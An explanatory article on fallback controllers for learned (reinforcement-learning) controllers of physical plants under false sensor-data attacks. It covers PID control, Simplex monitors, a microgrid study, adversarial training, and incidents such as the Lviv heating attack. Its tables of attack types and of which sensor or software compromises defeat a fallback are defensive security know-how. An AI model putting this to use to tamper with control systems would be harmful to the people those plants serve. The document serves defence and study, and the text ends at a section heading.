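# Proportional and PID controllers as a fallback for learned controllers under sensor-data attacks

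## The control loop, the two kinds of controller and false sensor data

A feedback controller holds a physical quantity, such as temperature, pressure or speed, near a chosen value by repeatedly measuring it and correcting the difference. Most industrial feedback loops do this with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a short formula with up to three adjustable numbers. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also trained neural networks for the same task using deep reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error. These learned controllers can outperform PID control on complicated processes.

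Both kinds of controller depend on their sensors. An intruder who can alter sensor data can push a process away from its proper operating point without touching the machinery, because the controller responds to a false value as it would to a true one. One proposed safeguard is to keep a simple P, PI or PID controller in reserve and switch to it when the neural network's input data look suspect. Whether switching helps depends on how each controller turns a reading into a command and how the intruder has altered the reading.

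### The feedback loop

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled, such as a tank, a generator or a vehicle. A sensor measures the quantity of interest, x, and sends the controller a reading, y. An operator supplies the setpoint, r, the value that x should have. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint to get the error, e = r − y, computes a command, u, and sends it to an actuator such as a heater, a valve or a motor. The actuator changes x, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. The controller calculates the error from y rather than x because it can observe the plant only through the sensor.

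A heated tank, simple enough for mental arithmetic, shows the loop at work. Let x be the temperature of the water in degrees above the surrounding air, and u the heater setting. Then

τ x′ = −x + K u

where x′ is the rate at which the temperature changes. The term −x stands for heat loss, which grows as the water gets warmer. The plant gain K is the number of degrees that one unit of heating sustains in the long run, and the time constant τ sets the pace. Take K = 1, τ = 10 seconds and a setpoint of r = 10. A heater fixed at 10 units brings a cold tank to 6.3 degrees after 10 seconds, to 9.5 after 30, and eventually to 10.

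So far there is no feedback. If a cold draught removes as much heat as two units of heating provide, the tank cools to 8 degrees and stays there.

### Proportional, integral and derivative action

A proportional (P) controller adds a correction in proportion to the error:

u = u₀ + Kp (r − y)

The constant u₀ is the command that holds the plant at the setpoint when nothing disturbs it, here r/K = 10. Control textbooks also call u₀ the "bias", but security researchers use that word for the error an attacker adds to a reading. The controller gain Kp, which is 4 for the tank, sets how strongly the command responds to the error. When the water is cold, the error is 10 and the command is 10 + 4 × 10 = 50 units. The tank now reaches 6.3 degrees in 2 seconds instead of 10, because feedback divides the time constant by 1 + K Kp = 5. That holds only if the heater can deliver 50 units. Every actuator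 has a lowest and a highest setting, and a heater with a maximum below 50 would run at that maximum for a while and warm the tank more slowly.

The draught still leaves a mark. Write d for a disturbance in heater units, so that d = −2, and set x′ to zero to find where the temperature settles when the reading is true:

x = [K Kp r + K (u₀ + d)] / (1 + K Kp)

The temperature settles at 48/5 = 9.6 degrees. Feedback has cut the loss from 2 degrees to 0.4, but the remaining 0.4 is permanent. A P controller raises the heater above u₀ only while there is an error, so some error has to remain to sustain the extra heat. Engineers call this error the steady-state offset. The textbook chapter *PID Control*, which swaps the meanings of K and Kp used here, gives an example with a larger offset, in which both gains are 1, u₀ is zero and the plant stops halfway to its setpoint.

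A higher gain shrinks the offset. On the tank, Kp = 19 would reduce it to 0.1 degrees. In plants with more delay than the tank, however, a high gain makes the response oscillate and eventually destabilizes the loop. A high gain also makes the loop more sensitive to errors in the reading, which enter at the same point as the setpoint but with the opposite sign.

Integral action removes the offset by another route. A proportional-integral (PI) controller also responds to the error accumulated so far:

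u = u₀ + Kp [ e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt ]

Here Tᵢ, the integral time, sets how quickly the integral term builds up. The loop cannot settle with a constant nonzero error, because the integral would keep growing and the command would keep changing. *PID Control* describes the integral as readjusting u₀ automatically, and early manufacturers sold it under the name "automatic reset". With Tᵢ = 10 seconds, the same draught lowers the tank's temperature by about 0.3 degrees before it returns to 10, and by then the integral term supplies exactly the two missing units of heat. The guarantee applies to the error that the controller computes, r − y, so if y is wrong, a PI controller brings the wrong reading to the setpoint.

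Integral windup is a known weakness of integral action that occurs when an actuator reaches its limit. If the heater is already at maximum output and the error persists, the integral keeps growing but can't increase the heating. The controller then needs time to work off the excess.

The full PID controller adds a term for the error's rate of change:

u = u₀ + Kp [ e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d de/dt ]

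The derivative term extends the current trend of the error in a straight line over the derivative time T_d and corrects for the error expected then. This steadies plants that respond late, but it also amplifies fast fluctuations in the reading. Suppose the tank's sensor signal carries a ripple of 0.1 degrees at 10 radians per second. The proportional term moves the heater by 0.4 units in response, while the derivative term, with T_d = 1 second, moves it by 4 units. Practical controllers therefore filter the derivative, which limits the amplification but does not eliminate it.

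### Controllers produced by deep reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats control as a long series of choices. At each time step the learning program receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the plant, and picks an action, here a command to the actuators. It then receives a reward, a score from a formula that the designer wrote beforehand. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so as to raise the expected total

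R₀ + γ R₁ + γ² R₂ + …

where R₀, R₁, R₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

For the tank, the state could be the last few readings, the action the heater setting, and the reward −(r − x)² minus a small penalty for moving the heater away from u₀. The network's choices are nearly random at first. The training program runs a batch of simulated warm-ups, compares the total reward that followed each action with the predicted total, adjusts the weights to make the better actions more likely, and repeats the process. Designers do most of this in simulation because a network may need thousands of attempts, and the early ones would ruin real equipment. They then usually fix the weights and connect the network to the plant, where it receives sensor readings instead of simulated states.

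Training a learned controller for the tank would be wasted effort. Control theory already gives the best rule for a linear plant with a quadratic reward, and it is a constant plus a fixed gain times the error. Learned controllers are more useful on more complex plants. A basic PID loop handles one reading and one command, whereas a network can take in dozens of readings and set several actuators together. A network can also control a plant whose response changes with its operating point, where one fixed gain would be too weak in some conditions and too strong in others. Its reward can combine several goals, such as accuracy, energy use and wear, that a PID designer has to reconcile by hand.

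A quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, has the first two of these difficulties. It moves in six ways, three of position and three of rotation, but has only four motors, and each rotor's lift grows with the square of its speed. In *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors Against Cyber-Attacks*, a bachelor's project at the University of Manchester, Belkadi (2024) trained a quadrotor flight controller with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far each update may change the policy, and tested it in simulation and on two real quadrotors. In industry, reinforcement-learning controllers guide actuators in closed-loop processes, alongside other networks used to detect faults and intrusions, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026), a review of 50 studies.

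With a learned controller, the operator gives up a formula that a person can read. The P formula shows that one extra degree in the reading lowers the tank's heater output by four units. In a network, this figure varies from state to state, and an engineer has to compute it from the weights.

### What an attack does to a reading

In false data injection, an attacker replaces or shifts the readings that a controller receives. With a perfect sensor, the altered reading is

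y(t) = x(t) + b(t)

where b is the difference between the false value and the true one. The common attacks differ in how b behaves over time. The table shows each of them on a tank whose true temperature is 10 degrees when the attack starts.

| Attack | What the controller receives | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | The true value plus a fixed b | With b = 2, the first false reading is 12 |
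| Drift | The true value plus a b that grows steadily | At 0.1 degrees per second, b reaches 2 after 20 seconds |
| Added noise | The true value plus a random b | Readings scatter around the true temperature |
| Replay | Readings recorded earlier | Data from a quiet hour run again while the water cools |
| Denial of service | The last reading to arrive before the interruption | The reading stays at 10 whatever the water does |

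*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) fits replay and denial of service into the same equation, even though no one chooses a value for b in these attacks. Many digital controllers keep using the last value received when data stop arriving, so blocking the signal has the same effect as adding a b that cancels every later change in the plant. The loop is then effectively open. With its reading frozen at 10, the tank's P controller holds the heater at 10 units, and the draught that lowered the temperature by 0.4 degrees under working feedback lowers it by the full 2.

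Intermittent blocking is milder. Teixeira and colleagues cite a theorem for the case where each reading has the same independent chance of being lost and the controller reuses the last one it received. If the loop was stable before the attack, it stays stable at any loss rate below 100 percent, provided that neither the plant nor the controller diverges on its own when the feedback is cut. The tank meets that condition under both P and PI control. Stability guarantees only that the temperature does not drift without limit, not how far it may drift.

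Losing messages at critical moments can matter more than losing them at random. Researchers at the University of British Columbia blocked selected encrypted messages between laboratory models of water-treatment plants and their cloud-based supervisory systems, The Brighter Side of News reported in *Researchers discover a new cyber threat to water and energy networks*. In one trial, clean-water pumping began about 15 minutes late; in another, a simulated valve stayed open more than nine minutes too long. The attacker needed control of a router along the path but did not have to read the messages.

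A drift can level off. Teixeira and colleagues study a bias that an attacker introduces gradually until it reaches a fixed level, because a slow change is harder to tell from ordinary operation than a jump.

All of these attacks occur while the controller is in service. Alsaidlani and colleagues distinguish false data injection from data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a network learns from, so the damage is in the weights before the plant starts. They also insist that researchers judge an attack on a controller inside the running loop, not from a single altered input, because each false reading changes the command, which changes the plant's state and therefore the next reading.

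### Sensor channel, controller software and actuator command

The phrase "false data injection" can refer to attacks on actuator commands as well as on sensor data. Belkadi uses it for an attack that alters the commands on their way from the controller to the quadrotor's motors. Teixeira and colleagues use separate terms in their equations for false sensor data and false actuator data. In *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, a survey of ways to restore a plant after an attack, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish three targets.

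An attack on the sensor channel changes y. The attacker may alter the message in the network or make the instrument itself produce a false reading. Lu and colleagues mention fake GPS signals that steered a yacht off course and ultrasonic waves that disturb drones' motion sensors. Checks on the network's software can miss this physical interference because the instrument sends the wrong value through the normal channel.

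An attack on the controller's software changes the rule that computes u from y. The survey's example is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that reprogrammed industrial controllers at Iranian nuclear facilities. An attack on the actuator command replaces or blocks u after the controller has computed it, without changing the reading or the rule.

Real attacks combine these methods. Teixeira and colleagues also list Stuxnet under replay, because one of its modes fed recorded data into the system while it disturbed the machinery. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with other US agencies that was updated in July 2026, describes intruders who manipulated data on operators' displays in several sectors, including water and energy. The same group changed the controllers' programs and disabled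 alarm and shutdown logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning staff.

Switching controllers changes only the rule that computes u from y. This can help against a false sensor reading if the new rule responds to it less harmfully or if the new controller uses a different sensor. It helps against altered software only if the intruder could not also reach the replacement controller. It does not help against a forged actuator command, because the plant never receives the command that the controller computed.

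### What the attacker knows and can reach

Relying on a fallback controller therefore assumes an attacker who can alter some or all of the sensor readings but cannot change the controllers' programs, the component that chooses between them, or the commands to the actuators. This is a strong assumption, since the FBI advisory describes intruders who got into controller programs. A fallback on the same device would offer little protection against them.

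Attackers within that limit still vary widely. Teixeira and colleagues rate them by what they know beforehand about the plant, the controller and the alarm system, which signals they can read, and which they can alter. A replay attack requires the ability to record and overwrite signals, but no knowledge of how the plant works. A constant-bias attack requires a limited model of the plant, but no information about its current state. The most demanding attack in their scheme stays completely hidden from the alarm system and requires complete knowledge of the plant, the controller and the alarm system.

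Few intruders seem to come near that last level. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reviews roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations, listed by the security firm Kaspersky for the second quarter of 2026. Most involved phishing, backdoors or ransomware, and only a handful reached the machinery. In one of those, the intruder ruined an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system by forcing valves open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide. The article argues that sending such a command is easy, but that choosing the valve positions that destroy a compressor takes knowledge of refrigeration engineering. Another attack, using malware aimed at Israeli water plants, failed because a coding error made the malware destroy itself before it did anything. The article predicts that the gap in expertise will narrow.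 Designers should therefore not rely on attackers lacking expertise, especially since replay and blocking require so little knowledge.

### A documented case: Lviv, January 2024

On the night of 22 January 2024, an attack on a municipal energy company in Lviv, Ukraine, cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in sub-zero weather. Repairs took almost two days. The most detailed account is *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), a report by the industrial security firm Dragos that draws on information from Ukraine's security service.

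The intruders may have entered the company's network nine months earlier, through a router exposed to the internet. In January they sent commands directly to the heating controllers over Modbus, a common industrial protocol. They replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked monitoring functions, so the operators could no longer see what the system was doing. They also made the controllers report inaccurate measurements. According to SecurityWeek, the controllers reported that the water was hot when it was cold, so the system stopped heating it.

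In the example tank, this corresponds to a positive b. A reading above the setpoint produces a negative error, so the controller turns the heater down while the water cools. The Lviv attack differs from the example because the attackers worked inside the controllers, not on the wire from the sensor. They targeted the controller software, but the effect was false sensor data.

The size and sophistication of the Lviv incident are in dispute. Trout's *FrostyGoop. A calmer look at the Lviv incident*, a page from another security vendor, contrasts the Dragos account with a response from SCADASEC, which cites Ukrainian sources and interprets the same evidence as a smaller and contested event. Neither the Dragos report nor the FBI advisory mentions a learned controller. The evidence on how learned controllers behave when their sensor readings are false comes from simulations and test rigs.

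## The case for a simple classical controller as the fallback

A fallback controller has an easier job than the one it replaces, because it only has to keep the plant within its limits until engineers have dealt with the problem. In the meantime it can be slow, wasteful or imprecise. The tank's P controller lets the temperature fall to 9.6 degrees in a draught, which would be a weakness in a main controller but hardly matters in a fallback if the water only has to stay above 6. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for verifying systems that contain neural networks, treats it as fundamental that the safe controller need not match what the advanced one can do.

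A fallback needs to be simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do, and it must not fail for the same reason as the main controller. An identical copy of a neural network would not meet the second requirement, because it would give the same wrong answer to the same deceptive input and fail at the same moment. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about learned components in general and recommends pairing different algorithms, or different kinds of sensor, that share fewer faults. A P or PID controller fits this recommendation because it is about as different from a neural network as a controller can be.

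### How the Simplex architecture works

In the 1990s, Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues turned this reasoning into a design called Simplex. They wanted to let operators try a new, complex controller on a running plant without endangering the plant if the software had a fault. Simplex has a main controller with good performance but no guarantees, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which of them drives the plant. It also relies on a safe set, the plant states from which the fallback is known to keep the plant within its limits.

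In each control period, a fraction of a second on most plants, the following happens:

1. The monitor reads the plant's state.
2. The main controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor calculates where that command would take the plant by the end of the period.
4. If the plant would stay within its limits throughout and finish inside the safe set, the monitor passes the command to the actuator. Otherwise it sends the fallback's command.

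The monitor checks against the safe set because checking against the limits alone would detect danger too late. As Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), physical systems have inertia. A car travelling at full speed five metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time.

The proof of safety is short. The plant starts in the safe set, and every command that the monitor passes or the fallback issues keeps it there. This argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it holds even if the network is badly trained, if an attacker has deceived it, or if an intruder has replaced it with a random number generator. Engineers therefore have to verify only the fallback and the monitor.

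### A safe set for the tank

To find a safe set, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity calculated from the plant's state. It is zero at the setpoint and positive everywhere else, and it falls while the fallback controls the plant. The energy of a marble rolling to rest at the bottom of a bowl behaves this way.

Suppose that the water in the tank, once warm, has to stay between 6 and 14 degrees. The heater delivers anything from 0 to 20 units, and draughts or warm spells amount to at most 2 units of heating either way. Let z = x − 10 be the distance from the setpoint. With a true reading, the P controller's command is u = 10 − 4z, and the tank's equation becomes

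10 z′ = −5z + d

Take V = z² as the Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is

V′ = 2 z z′ = −z² + 0.2 z d

Without a disturbance, V falls everywhere except at the setpoint. With a disturbance of up to 2 units, the second term is at most 0.4 times the size of z, so V still falls whenever the temperature is more than 0.4 degrees from the setpoint. This matches the 0.4-degree offset that the draught caused under P control.

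More than 2.5 degrees from the setpoint, the formula gives an output above the heater's maximum of 20 units or below zero. At 6 degrees, however, the heater at full power supplies 20 units against a heat loss of 6 and a draught of 2, so the water still warms. At 14 degrees, with the heater off, the water cools even in a warm spell. The same holds at every temperature in between, so the whole range from 6 to 14 degrees, or V ≤ 16, is a safe set.

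Suppose a learned controller runs the tank, issuing one command per second, and an attack makes it propose switching the heater off. The monitor predicts the temperature one second ahead as 0.905x + 0.095(u + d), using the worst draught, d = −2. At 7 degrees, the prediction is 6.14, and the monitor passes the command. If no draught is blowing, the water is at 6.33 degrees a second later. The learned controller proposes zero heat again, but the prediction is now 5.54, so the monitor switches to the fallback. The P formula gives 24.7 units, the heater supplies its maximum of 20, and the water is back at 7.6 degrees within a second.

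All of this assumes an accurate temperature reading. With a biased reading, y = x + b, the fallback's command becomes u = 10 − 4(z + b). This adds −0.8bz to V′, so V can increase in states where the proof showed it decreasing. A monitor that receives the same biased reading also checks the wrong state.

In most plants, errors are harder to recover from than in the tank. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a real inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright. If the rod leans too far, no command can bring it back, so the safe set contains only some of the states the pendulum can reach. The main controller was a small neural network. The researchers call the fallback a "standard proportional controller". It multiplies the errors in two angles and two speeds by fixed gains. Because it uses the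 speeds, it also has something like derivative action.

Their safe set is an ellipsoid, the four-dimensional counterpart of V ≤ 16. They searched for the largest one that fits inside the region from which the fallback brings the rod back upright. They tested it by sampling states on its boundary while varying the parameters of their model by 5 percent. The fallback recovered from every sampled state, although sampling can't rule out an exception. When they pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards a fall, and the monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the rod back near the vertical.

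They also left out the one-step-ahead prediction, because the computer had little time to spare and the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate. The omission caused no trouble in their experiments, but a monitor without this prediction lacks the full Simplex guarantee, since one bad command could in principle carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region.

### S3A: Simplex against malware

Simplex was originally meant to protect against programmers' mistakes. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) used it to defend against malware, with Stuxnet as the main example. Because Simplex assumes nothing about the main controller, it also tolerates one that an intruder has rewritten, as long as the intruder cannot also rewrite the fallback and the monitor.

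Early Simplex designs did not meet that condition. They ran all three components on one computer, so an intruder who controlled the operating system controlled all three. A later version, System-Level Simplex, moved the fallback and the monitor to a separate chip. Mohan and colleagues built on this separation and tested it on an inverted pendulum. Their main controller ran 50 times a second on an ordinary Linux computer, while the fallback and the monitor ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer configures for a particular task. The FPGA collected the sensor readings, kept one copy for the fallback and the monitor, and sent another to the computer. It also had final control over every command to the motor.

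Mohan and colleagues then added the control program's timing to what the monitor checks. Control programs repeat the same short calculation, and on the researchers' computer almost all runs took times within a band of about 0.6 microseconds. Malicious code that does extra work changes the timing. The chip switches to the fallback if the control program takes too long, finishes too soon or starts at the wrong moment, or if the computer is busy when it should be idle. To imitate an intrusion, the researchers inserted loops of arithmetic into the control code. An intruder who reproduced the normal timing would still face the ordinary Simplex check on the pendulum.

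The timing check offers little protection against false sensor data, because a controller that receives a false reading still runs its usual code at its usual pace. S3A's protection against false data depends on how the sensors are wired. An intruder in the Linux computer can distort the readings sent to the main controller but not the copy that stays on the chip, while an intruder who tampers with the sensor itself distorts both.

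### A learned controller and a proportional fallback on a microgrid

The next step was to use a neural network as the main controller. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey of control in communication networks, credits Phan and colleagues with the Neural Simplex Architecture, which combines a neural controller with a verified baseline and a monitor. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied it to electricity supply. This study is the most relevant test of the Simplex argument because it includes a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning, a proportional fallback and a deliberate attack on the network.

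A microgrid is a small electrical network with its own generators and consumers that can run with or without a connection to the main grid. The learned controller had to keep the voltage from a set of solar panels within 3 percent of 480 volts. The researchers trained it with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which uses an actor network to choose commands and a critic network to estimate their long-run reward. They penalised the actor heavily for any command that would make the monitor switch to the fallback controller.

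The fallback was a droop controller, a standard device in power systems that Damare and colleagues describe as a type of proportional controller. It adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to the difference between the power the solar unit should deliver and the power it actually delivers. It has no integral or derivative term, so the study gives no direct evidence about PI or PID fallbacks.

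Damare and colleagues proved the fallback safe with a barrier certificate, a close relative of the Lyapunov function. This is a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive in all others. It also has to satisfy

h′ + σ(h) ≥ 0

while the fallback is in charge, where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The closer h comes to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A plant that starts with h above zero therefore never becomes unsafe. On the tank, h = 16 − z² would do. On the microgrids, h was a polynomial with 41, 67 or 92 terms, depending on how many power sources were connected. A simple control formula can thus still need a fairly elaborate proof when the plant itself is complicated.

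Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicted the value of h one period ahead and subtracted the largest possible prediction error. It switched to the fallback if the result was zero or less, or if any quantity could cross its operating limit within that period. To test whether this rule was too cautious, the researchers connected a dummy controller that steadily raised the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched about three control periods before the voltage would have crossed the limit.

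In normal operation, the network was clearly the better controller. It also had a smaller average error than the droop controller once the voltage had settled, and it never caused a switch in these runs. The last column of the table covers the attack.

| Microgrid | Settling time, network | Settling time, droop controller | Harmful states found among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, connected to the main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 8 |
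| Solar panels and diesel generator, on their own | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 6 |
| Solar panels, diesel generator and battery, on their own | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 5 |

Damare and colleagues attacked the actor by using the critic to find small changes to its input that would lower its expected reward. They kept the changes that made the actor issue a command from which the fallback might not have recovered. Such inputs were rare, at most 8 in 100,000 starting states. All of them led to an unsafe voltage when the network ran alone, but none did when the monitor and fallback were in place. The low count applies to one attack method with one setting, and the researchers note that it depends on how well the network has been trained. Even a rare input is enough for an attacker who can search for it beforehand.

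Whether the fallback protects against false sensor data depends on what data it and the monitor receive during the attack. The proof and the switching rule both use the plant's true state, and none of the tests gave the monitor or the droop controller false data. Damare and colleagues do not say outright what these two components read while the network was under attack. They describe the altered states as inputs to the actor, but they also start simulated runs "from" these states, as if the plant were really in them. On either interpretation, the monitor had accurate data about the plant.

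The same could be true of a real attack on this set-up. The network ran on a computer outside the simulator, and a relay sent it the plant's state over an ordinary internet connection. An attacker who altered data on that connection would corrupt only the network's inputs. But the network and the droop controller used the same two current measurements, so an attacker who altered those at the source would corrupt the inputs of both. The monitor has little room for measurement errors. In the dummy test, it switched at an average of 492.1 volts, 2.3 volts below the limit of 494.4, so a voltage reading that much too low would have used up the margin.

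The journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), extends the method to plants whose equations engineers know only approximately, within a known error bound. In its tests, too, switches came on average only a few control periods before a violation. The error bound gives some protection against a poor model of the plant, but not against an attacker who chooses the error in the sensor reading.

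### Does the fallback have to be simple?

Mehmood and colleagues dispute the premise that someone has to prove the fallback safe in advance. They note that plants with linear equations and linear limits have a standard method for designing a safe fallback and monitor together. Nonlinear plants have no direct method, which they consider a reason Simplex is not more widely used.

In Black-Box Simplex, the fallback can be any controller, including another neural network. Whenever the main controller proposes a command, the fallback adds a plan of further commands that should keep the plant safe from then on. The monitor checks the whole sequence by simulating the plant or, if disturbances are possible, by calculating every state the plant could reach. If the sequence passes, the monitor sends the main controller's command to the plant and stores the rest. If it fails, or if the check takes too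 long, the monitor continues with the last plan that passed. The plant always follows a plan that the monitor has checked, so it stays safe even if both controllers produce nonsense. Mehmood and colleagues used the method to steer 15 simulated F-16s across a circle without any two coming closer than 1,500 feet, although the neural networks flying them caused a collision when used without it.

The case for a classical fallback is weaker when there is enough computing power and an accurate model, because a calculation can then provide the guarantee without relying on a simple controller. That calculation has to finish in time on every cycle, though, whereas a P controller needs only one multiplication. Both methods need to know the plant's true state at the start.

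Unlike a feedback controller, a stored plan needs no further sensor readings, which is an advantage when the sensors are under attack. For the tank, the plan could simply be to hold the heater at 10 units. Water that starts anywhere between 6 and 14 degrees then drifts to between 8 and 12, depending on the draught, and never leaves the permitted range. But a fixed command cannot steady a plant that is unstable on its own, so the pendulum would fall over.

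### The conditions for a safe switch

A Simplex design protects a plant against false data only if the monitor and the fallback have a true reading. S3A and the pendulum experiment both try to provide one by connecting the sensors to the trusted part of the system, which then passes the data to the main controller. Nesti and colleagues did the same on a second machine, a small rover that drove itself along a corridor. The network, the fallback and the monitor all relied on distances from one lidar, a laser rangefinder, which the trusted part read first. Only a separate program used the rover's camera, to find a QR code marking the end of the course. An intruder in the untrusted part could have falsified the distances sent to the network without misleading the fallback, but a forged signal at the lidar would have misled all three. The researchers tested neither case. They simulated an attack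 by doubling the network's speed commands. The safety system slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

The fallback and the monitor must also be out of the intruder's reach. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) recommends one complex controller that is connected to the network and open to updates, and a second, unconnected one that no attacker can reach. Its monitor runs in a trusted execution environment, a section of the processor that ordinary software cannot alter. The paper advises against putting the main controller there too, particularly if it uses machine learning, because a large program is hard to verify and gives an attacker more to exploit. This is a security reason for simplicity, in addition to the mathematical one.

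Longari and colleagues tested CyFence on a simulated car with anti-lock brakes. The car normally took 62.9 metres to slow from 35 to 5 metres per second, but 90.7 metres when an attacker changed the wheel-slip setpoint from 0.12 to 0.9. With CyFence, which detected the attack after 0.18 seconds and switched to a backup controller, it took 63.9 metres. The main controller was a PID controller, not a learned one, and the backup was an unaltered copy of it. A copy was enough because the attacker had tampered with the original rather than exploited a flaw in its design. An identical copy of a neural network would not help against an input that makes the network err. CyFence also assumes that incoming sensor data is trustworthy, so these results do not apply to forged readings.

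The fallback can keep the system within its limits only if the actuator is strong enough. The tank's heater, with a maximum output of 20 units, can hold the water at the lower limit of 6 degrees against a draught of up to 14 units. If its maximum were 12, a draught of more than 6 units would cool the water below the limit whatever the controller did.

Finally, the plant must still be in the safe set when the fallback takes over. The Simplex monitor ensures this by checking each command before it reaches the actuator. A system that waits for an alarm, as CyFence does, cannot ensure this, because the attacker controls the plant until the alarm goes off. A braking car lost about a metre to the delay, but a pendulum might already be falling by the time the fallback takes over.

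These conditions separate the attacks that a fallback can handle from those it can't, if the actuator is strong enough and the switch comes in time:

| What the attacker alters | What the monitor and fallback read | Does the safety proof still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The learned controller's program, weights or output | True data | Yes, if they run on protected hardware |
| The data on their way to the learned controller only | True data | Yes |
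| A sensor that only the learned controller uses | True data | Yes |
| A sensor that all of them use, or its connection | False data | No |
| The program of the monitor or the fallback | True or false data | No |
| The command after it has left the monitor | True data | No |

The attack in Lviv would have defeated a fallback that relied on the heating controllers' measurements, because those controllers were the source of the false values. A fallback with its own thermometer, processor, and connection to the valves and pumps might have kept the heating on.

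### What operators and regulators ask for

In 2018, Google and DeepMind described a broadly similar fallback for a learned system that controlled the cooling in some of Google's data centres. Local control systems checked each recommended action against the operators' limits. If operators switched off AI control, the cooling returned to the conventional rules that had run it before.

Regulators ask for a fallback in broader terms. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its international partners issued guidance on AI in operational technology that calls for human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make a high-risk AI system robust, but leaves the choice of backup to the provider. It also requires such systems to resist outsiders who try to manipulate them, including through inputs designed to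 make a model err.

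## The case for training the learned controller to withstand attack

The Simplex guarantee no longer holds when the monitor and the fallback rely on the same false sensor data as the learned controller. Adversarial training addresses this by exposing the network to false readings while it learns, so that the finished policy allows for them. The same controller then runs before, during and after an attack.

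Supporters of this approach can point to the drawbacks of switching to a fallback. The fallback takes over when conditions are worst and may have to run the plant for a long time; the repairs in Lviv took almost two days. In the microgrid study by Damare and colleagues, the droop controller settled the voltage more slowly than the learned controller. Someone or something also has to detect the attack, and an alarm sensitive enough to catch subtle attacks will sometimes trigger a switch to the weaker controller when there is no attack.

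Safety filters that rely on the same sensors do not help either. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a study of drones under sensor attack, points out that false GPS signals can gradually shift a drone's estimated position, so that a filter accepts every command while the drone flies off course.

### The decision problem with an adversary

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual mathematical framework. It adds an adversary to the ordinary reinforcement-learning problem of states, actions and rewards. The adversary sees the true state x and shows the controller a reading y from an allowed set B(x). The controller chooses its action based on y, but the plant's next state depends on x and that action. If the tank is at 10 degrees and an attacker can shift the thermometer reading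 by at most 2 degrees, B(10) contains every reading from 8 to 12.

Training then looks for the policy π that does best against the most damaging adversary ν:

max over π, min over ν, of the expected value of R₀ + γ R₁ + γ² R₂ + …

If the policy is fixed, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement-learning task with the sign of every reward reversed. Finding the best policy against an adversary is harder. Zhang and colleagues proved that among policies that act only on the current reading, there may be none that is best from every starting state, because doing better from one state can mean doing worse from another. In one of their examples, which has three states, the policy that is optimal without an adversary gets zero reward when the adversary is present, and a policy that picks actions at random does better.

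They also proved that the loss of long-run reward is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed false reading can cause. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest single reward, which is very large for typical values of γ. At γ = 0.99 it is about 19,800 times that reward, but no policy can lose more than 200 times that reward. The limit is therefore useful only if false readings change the action probabilities by less than about 1 percent.

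The result has been more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for policies whose actions change sharply between neighbouring readings, which made three standard algorithms more robust across ten simulated tasks. For a controller like the tank's, such a penalty in effect favours low gain.

### Training against an opponent

In the 2020 tests, mixing attacked readings into the training data either made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, attributed this to weak opponents. They trained a second network as the adversary, alternating between training it and training the controller, so that the controller kept facing attacks adapted to its current behavior. The learned adversary was much stronger than earlier ones.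 It made a simulated robot walk in the wrong direction, whereas a previous attack had only stopped it.

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained a wind-farm controller alongside opponents that injected measurement errors, including coordinated errors in several sensors. This controller was more robust than one trained with pre-programmed noise. The study used a small test case, and how best to train controllers for large farms remains an open question.

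### Why stronger training attacks are not always better

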